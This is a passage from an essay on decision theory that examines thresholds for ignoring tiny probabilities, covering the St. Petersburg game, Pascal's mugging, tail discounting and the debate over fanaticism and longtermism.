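In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but does not have to. According to Kosonen, he used this to give a reasonable value to the Pasadena game, a variant of the St. Petersburg game with losses as well as prizes. If the coin first lands heads on toss n, the player receives 2ⁿ/n écus when n is odd and pays 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The tosses contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Their sum in that order approaches 0.69, but a different order can produce any total, and nothing in the game makes one order correct. With a threshold, only a finite number of terms remain, and their order makes no difference. Buffon's 1/10,000 leaves 13 terms and a value of about 0.73 écus.

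On Smith's view, Pascal may keep his wallet, but he is not irrational if he hands it over. Bradley Monton disagreed in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argued that in situations like the mugging and the St. Petersburg game, people who maximize expected utility will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". He concluded that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, regardless of the utilities involved.

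The St. Petersburg game causes this trouble even if the number of tosses is limited. If A stops after 2,000 tosses, the expected value is 1,000 écus, but a player who paid that much would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it back. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) finds paying a huge price for a shortened game even more paradoxical than paying it for the endless one, which is the better game. He takes this to support Monton.

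Monton's own threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 · 10⁻¹⁶, which is roughly the chance of tossing 51 heads in a row. Kosonen reports that Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason, so no single number is correct for everybody. He therefore avoids Nicolaus Bernoulli's difficulty of saying exactly where the limit lies. His view is also closer to Smith's, because two people with different thresholds may respond differently to the same offer without either being irrational. But a subjective threshold would not suit Jakob Bernoulli's judges, who needed a common standard.

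Monton's threshold is low enough to leave people who adopt it open to some muggings. Russell's mugger, at 10⁻¹⁶, falls below it by a factor of only five, and in the same dialogue Pascal says he might put the next mugger's chance at 10⁻¹². Someone with Monton's threshold would have to take that mugger seriously and, for a large enough reward, give up the wallet. Kosonen points out more generally that if utility has no cap and the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, then for any sure good, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some finite good is better. Someone who accepted such gambles would almost certainly end up as poor as the people Monton wants to help.

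### What the thresholds imply for the coin game

The table shows what each threshold makes the St. Petersburg game worth if one drops every single prize with a probability below it.

| Threshold | Last toss counted | Largest prize counted (écus) | Value of the game (écus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1/10,000 | 13 | 4,096 | 6.5 |
| Diderot, 1/20,000 | 14 | 8,192 | 7 |
| Condorcet, 1/144,768 | 17 | 65,536 | 8.5 |
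| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | about 563 trillion | 25 |

Monton's threshold is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, but it gives a price of 25 écus, less than four times Buffon's. That is still more than the 20 écus that Cramer thought no sensible person would pay. The largest prize is also far more than anyone has. In a game played with real money, the limit on A's wealth, which made Buffon stop at 30 tosses, lowers the price well before Monton's threshold has any effect. Monton's threshold makes a difference when someone can promise almost unlimited utility, as the mugger does.

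### One-in-a-million risks

People sensibly guard against many risks far smaller than 1/10,000. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several examples. Airlines train pilots to handle engine failures, although the chance that one causes a fatal crash is at most about one in a million per flight. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per century. The essay also estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million.

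Under Buffon's threshold, all these risks count as zero, and a pedestrian in a hurry has no reason to take even a second to look for cars. The pedestrian's risk is slightly above Condorcet's threshold of about 6.9 in a million, so the pedestrian should look, but the risk estimate is so rough that the true figure could easily be below the threshold. The airline and the astronomers could still ignore their risks. Under Monton's threshold, all of them should take precautions, since a one-in-a-million risk is two billion times his limit.

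The essay allows that some of these precautions may cost too much, but points out that finding out requires comparing their costs with their benefits. Someone who follows Buffon has no need to compare them, because he has already set the benefit to zero.

Buffon's defenders could say that people adopt such precautions as general policies. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this view of seatbelts. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a driver who buckles up for a single trip may be acting on a commitment to reduce that larger risk. The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian, since someone who crossed a road once a day for 50 years without looking would have about a 14% chance of serious injury, far above any of these thresholds.

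This is a reasonable account of why people wear seatbelts, but it would create a problem for Buffon. If each crossing belongs to a lifetime of crossings, then each day of a 56-year-old man's life belongs to a year in which he has a 3.5% chance of dying. His risk of dying today, on which Buffon based his threshold, would then no longer count as zero. The reply also does little to address the case of someone who takes a dangerous flight only once.

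A threshold of one in a billion would allow all these precautions and still rule out both of Russell's muggers. But so would one in a hundred billion, and neither Buffon's method nor Condorcet's offers a way to choose between them. In a comment on the forum essay, a reader suggests that the size of a probability may be the wrong test. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking program had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction, the reader would take that chance at face value, but considers the mugger's 10⁻¹⁶ different because Pascal more or less made it up.

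*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, similarly argues that evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. People would then round the probabilities in their beliefs before making any decision, which avoids some of the objections to Monton's rule. This may well be the right response to the mugger, but it cannot solve the St. Petersburg game, because the probability that a fair coin first lands heads on the 51st toss is known to be exactly 1/2⁵¹.

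## Objections in the debate over fanaticism

### Long shots above the threshold

Most philosophers who defend a threshold today want it to prevent fanaticism, but any threshold, including Monton's, rules out only the long shots below it. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) object that a gamble with a 0.000011 chance of winning, which a threshold of 0.00001 still allows, is hardly more sensible than one with a 0.00001 chance.

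Buffon's threshold has the same drawback. If every happy year counts equally, a man of 56 should give up his remaining 14 years or so for a 1/9,999 chance of living another 140,000, although he will almost certainly die at once. If the chance is 1/10,001, he should not give up even one day, however long the life offered.

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. Each trade looks like a good one, but after 50,000 of them the chance of any extra life is below 1 in 10²¹. Buffon's threshold would help only a little. Someone who used it would make the first 9,205 trades and refuse the next, which would leave him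 a 1 in 9,993 chance of living past that night.

One reply, which Beckstead and Thomas credit to Martin Peterson, is that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say exactly which long shots are objectionable, so nobody should expect an exact limit. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the 9,206th trade is no worse than the one before, but it does not address the thousands of earlier trades. After 5,000 trades the chance is down to 1 in 149, still far above any vague zone around 1/10,000. A higher threshold would stop the trading sooner, but it would also mean ignoring more of the ordinary risks that people sensibly guard against.

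### Dividing one risk into many

Any outcome can be divided into more specific outcomes with smaller probabilities. Barrington and Kosonen both object that a sizeable risk can disappear in this way. Buffon's man of 56 has a 3.5% chance of dying within the year. If he lists death on each of the 365 days as a separate outcome, each has a probability a little under 1/10,000. Under Buffon's rule he should ignore them all, and so treat his risk of dying that year as zero.

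Kosonen considers the reply that one should group outcomes by utility, so that two outcomes count as different only if the person prefers one to the other. This removes irrelevant details, such as whether it rains on the day a man dies. But the man presumably prefers dying in December to dying in January, because he gets eleven more months of life. Each day of death is therefore still a separate outcome, and his risk of dying is still treated as zero. Kosonen's own example is a dart that gives a different utility for each point it might hit. Each point has a probability of zero, so even lowering the threshold would not stop any of them from being ignored.

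A better solution is to ask how likely the man is to die by a given day, much as Nicolaus sometimes asked how likely a player was to win at least a given prize.

### The free ticket

Suppose someone receives a free ticket in Buffon's lottery of 10,000 tickets. He cannot lose anything and might win a fortune. But if his hope of winning is zero, as Buffon held, having the ticket is no better than not having it. This violates dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better.

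According to Kosonen, Monton replies that expected utility theory has the same fault. A prize for hitting one exact point with a dart adds nothing to expected utility, because the probability of hitting that point is zero. But that case requires infinitely many possible results, while Buffon's threshold has the fault even in a lottery of ordinary size.

If one treats small probabilities as zero, a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning is no better than no ticket. The obvious repair is to use small probabilities as tie-breakers, which makes the free ticket better. But if the ticket costs even the smallest coin, there is no longer a tie, and under this rule one should refuse it however large the prize.

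Kosonen also shows that tie-breakers do not always prevent violations of dominance. In her example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the threshold is 0.03 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Number | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52–100 | $0 | $0 |

B is the same as A except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on the number 50, so B is clearly better. But the $100 prize has a probability of only 1% in A and 2% in B, so one ignores it in both and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A then has an expected value of 50/99 · 10 = $5.05, and B has an expected value of 49/98 · 10 = $5. This ranks A strictly above B, so a tie-breaking rule would not apply. The ranking is wrong because raising the prize on the number 50 moves that outcome into the group that is ignored.

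### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas offer a more careful version of the idea, which they call tail discounting. One ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, removes a slice of probability equal to the threshold from each end, and calculates the expected utility of what remains, using the removed slices only to break ties.

In Kosonen's example, the top and bottom slices each have a probability of 3%. A's top slice contains its 1% chance of $100 and 2 percentage points of its chance of $10, while B's contains its 2% chance of $100 and 1 percentage point of its chance of $10. Removing both slices leaves each gamble with a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing, so each is worth 0.48 · 10/0.94, or about $5.11. The tie is broken in favor of B because its top slice is better.

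Tail discounting also handles the case of the man who divided his year into days. If dying earlier is worse, the bottom 1/10,000 covers death on the first day and a small part of the second. The rest of the year's risk, about 3.45%, still counts. He can ignore the chance of dying today and still take the chance of dying this year seriously, which is close to what Buffon seems to have wanted. He still goes wrong if he puts off making his will one day at a time, because he never considers more than a day's risk.

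Treating probabilities below a threshold as zero still gives extreme results near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

Tail discounting also makes the value of a gamble depend on what else might happen to the person. Kosonen notes that it can require paying the mugger if an equally good outcome is likely enough for some other reason. Suppose Pascal already has a 1/1,000 chance of reaching a heaven better than anything the mugger offers. With a threshold of 1/10,000, the top slice contains only part of his chance of heaven. The mugger's 10¹⁸ happy days are outside the slice and count in full, so Pascal hands over his wallet. In another version Kosonen describes, only changes from what the person would otherwise have count, and Pascal can refuse. But she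 notes that it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching at least one.

### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no precise version of the view avoids such problems. In some gambles every outcome is improbable, and nobody should ignore all the outcomes. A discounter therefore needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. According to Cibinel, any such procedure, even one whose threshold varies with the context, either leads to choices as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or produces cyclic preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

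Pascal's hope of heaven is an example of the fanatical result. Kosonen gives an example of the cyclic result, which arises if one ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. A machine again picks a number from 1 to 100, and one ignores any state with a probability below 2%. Option A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

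- Between A and B, the numbers 1 and 2 have the same results, so they form one state with a probability of 2%. It counts, and A is worth $20 against B's $10.
- Between B and C, only the number 1 favors C. It has a probability of 1%, so one ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1.
- Between C and A, the numbers 1 and 2 have different results, so they are separate states of 1% each. One ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing.

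Whichever option this person chooses, he prefers one of the others.

As *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism* explains, real choices usually change the probability of an existing risk, so a full rejection of fanaticism has to cover small changes in probability too. Condorcet's threshold is a good illustration, because he applied it to increases in risk. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that rejecting fanaticism in this way conflicts with some very plausible principles.

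One objection starts with a gamble that has 150,000 equally likely outcomes. A trade adds 1 écu to every outcome and then takes 150,000 écus from one of them. The loss has a probability of 1/150,000, which is below Condorcet's threshold, so the trade looks like pure gain to someone who treats such probabilities as zero. But after 150,000 trades, each taking the money from a different outcome, every outcome has gained and lost 150,000 écus, and the person is back where he started even though each trade looked like an improvement.

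Tail discounting avoids this cycle because it ignores only the two ends of the ranking of outcomes. Tiny shifts in probability still count in full in the middle of the ranking, so a large enough prize there can justify any sacrifice for a tiny increase in its probability.

### A money pump

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, raises a different problem. People who treat small probabilities as zero violate Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. It requires that anyone who prefers X to Y also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the alternative is the same in both cases. Violating it exposes them to a money pump, a series of offers that leads to a sure loss.

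An invented game shows how this can happen. A coin is about to be tossed. The player gets nothing on tails, but on heads he can choose between 100 écus and a ticket with a 1/6,000 chance of 10 million écus. He uses Buffon's threshold, and for simplicity his utility equals the amount of money he wins.

If the coin lands heads, he will choose the ticket, which is then worth about 1,667 écus to him. But before the toss, his chance of winning the 10 million is only 1/12,000, which he treats as zero. Because he foresees that he will choose the ticket, he considers the game worthless and would pay 10 écus to have the ticket withdrawn, leaving him an even chance of 100 écus. He could have had the same chance for nothing by turning the ticket down after the toss. Under tail discounting, the ticket is worth about 667 écus after heads, but he would still pay to have it withdrawn.

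The player could avoid the loss by resolving beforehand to take the 100 écus and sticking to it, but he would then have to turn down a ticket that he much prefers by that point. Smith and Monton answered an earlier objection, from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, by proposing that people judge similar choices together. Kosonen points out that this reply is not available here. The loss of 10 écus is minor and less troubling than the fact that the player values the same ticket at 1,667 écus or at nothing depending on whether someone has tossed a coin yet.

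### Many people with a small chance each

In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many defenders could try to stop it, each with a negligible chance of success. Suppose there are 50,000 of them and each has a 1/20,000 chance. If they all try, they have about a 92% chance of saving everyone. But if they all follow Buffon's rule, each treats his own chance as zero and won't make even a trivial sacrifice to try, so nobody stops the asteroid and everyone dies.

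Buffon's lottery of death leads to a similar result. If 10,000 people are each offered one écu to hold a ticket, each should accept under his rule, even though one of them will certainly die. Kosonen concludes that discounters must give up the principle that whatever is better in prospect for each person is better overall. This is a considerable drawback, since people often use the principle to justify risks that fall on many people.

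One reply is that people should consider what they can achieve together, in which case the defenders would all try to stop the asteroid. But deciding who belongs to the group is difficult. Among 10,190 men of 56, about one dies every day, so if they reasoned as a group they could not treat the daily risk as zero, and Buffon would lose the example on which he based his threshold. Reasoning as a group gives people less reason to take the mugger's offer seriously. If each had a chance of 10⁻¹⁶, it would take a trillion Pascals, each with his own mugger, to bring the combined chance up to 1/10,000. At 10⁻¹², it would take only 100 million.

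### What the alternatives cost

Beckstead and Thomas use the devil's trades to argue that every theory has a serious cost. If each trade is an improvement, and if whatever is better than a better option is itself better, then the last ticket is better than the first. One must therefore accept one of three views:

- A reckless theory is essentially a fanatical one.
- A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a good, however much larger the good becomes.
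- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Tail discounting and a cap on utility are both timid. Beckstead and Thomas use two gambles on a fair coin to show how strange a cap can be. One gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close to the cap, the extra second of misery can make the 10⁸⁰-year gamble worse. Tail discounting does better here because a probability of 1/2 is far above the threshold.

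A cap on value can also favor long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that its past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the cap, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the past was horrible, may therefore be better.

Reckless theories have their own difficulties with the St. Petersburg game. If utility has no upper limit, raising the prizes, as Menger did, makes the game better than any prize it can pay. Whatever the player wins, he would rather exchange it for another game, and would presumably pay a fee to do so. A reckless person would also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilization that spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to create infinite value,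 instead of building a utopia, because it can never be completely certain that the search is hopeless.

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) defends funding speculative research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence over saving one life for certain. Many people would consider this case a good reason to reject fanaticism, but Wilkinson accepts it because the alternatives seem worse. *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism* explains that one way to avoid fanaticism is to let the ranking of two gambles change when all their payoffs grow in the same proportion, as it can when utility is capped. The other is to accept that, for some pair of nearly equal probabilities, no prize at the lower one is better than any prize at the higher one, as happens when probabilities below a threshold are treated as zero.

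Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before deciding how to help people today, because the value of past lives can affect which gamble is better. This seems to be a serious objection to capping the total value of the world. It also applies to tail discounting if one ranks whole histories of the world as outcomes.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism that applies only to rescuing people. Kowalczyk considers it compatible with some kinds of probability discounting, so accepting a threshold may not settle every question about fanaticism. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks, but that the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its rejection are irrational. This position is closer to Smith's permission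 to ignore small probabilities than to Monton's requirement to do so.

Uncertainty about which theory is right may favor the fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas show that if one weighs theories by expected utility, any confidence in a reckless theory makes one's preferences reckless. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that even a 1 in 10 billion chance that fanaticism is true is enough. One could treat that chance as zero under Buffon's threshold, but not under Monton's lower one. Putting the chance that low would be overconfident anyway. The better reply is to reject this way of weighing theories, for example by acting on the theory one finds most plausible.

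### Longtermism and uncertain estimates

Longtermists hold that present choices matter most for their effects on the far future. They often argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction is very valuable, because so many people may live in the future. Kosonen denies that one can reject this argument by ignoring tiny probabilities.

*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* addresses the objection that the risk of extinction is itself too small to count. It reports that the implications of the simplest form of discounting are unclear here. The problem of division applies again, since extinction could be one outcome or many, depending on how finely one describes its causes. Tail discounting would ignore extinction only if the combined probability of extinction and everything worse were below the threshold, and according to the summary, it probably is not.

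A harder objection is that one person has almost no chance of preventing extinction. Kosonen replies that people should consider what they can do together, as in the asteroid case. She estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000, and regards this as conservative. That reduction is above Condorcet's threshold and far above Monton's, but only a tenth of Buffon's. Her reply therefore works for most modern discounters, but someone who kept to Buffon's number would need a larger group or a more optimistic estimate. Tarsney argues more generally that, because people are so uncertain about the world, any minimally rational view must very often rank options by expected value. He still leaves people some freedom to depart from that ranking in sufficiently extreme cases.

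Kosonen's 1 in 100,000 is an estimate, unlike the chance of winning a lottery with 100,000 tickets. The difference matters if people round down their uncertain beliefs rather than the probabilities in their decisions, as Rethink Priorities proposes. In the coin game with the ticket, the player knows the odds exactly, so he would have no reason to round them down, and nobody could exploit him.

By this standard, Buffon's own examples give no reason for rounding down, because anyone can count the tickets in his lottery, and his mortality table is ample evidence that the daily risk of death is not zero. Estimates of extinction risk fall somewhere between these cases and the mugger's promise, but rounding them down still requires care. If each of the 50,000 asteroid defenders rounded his own chance of success down to zero for lack of precise evidence, they would still all die, although they might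 have good evidence that together they would succeed.
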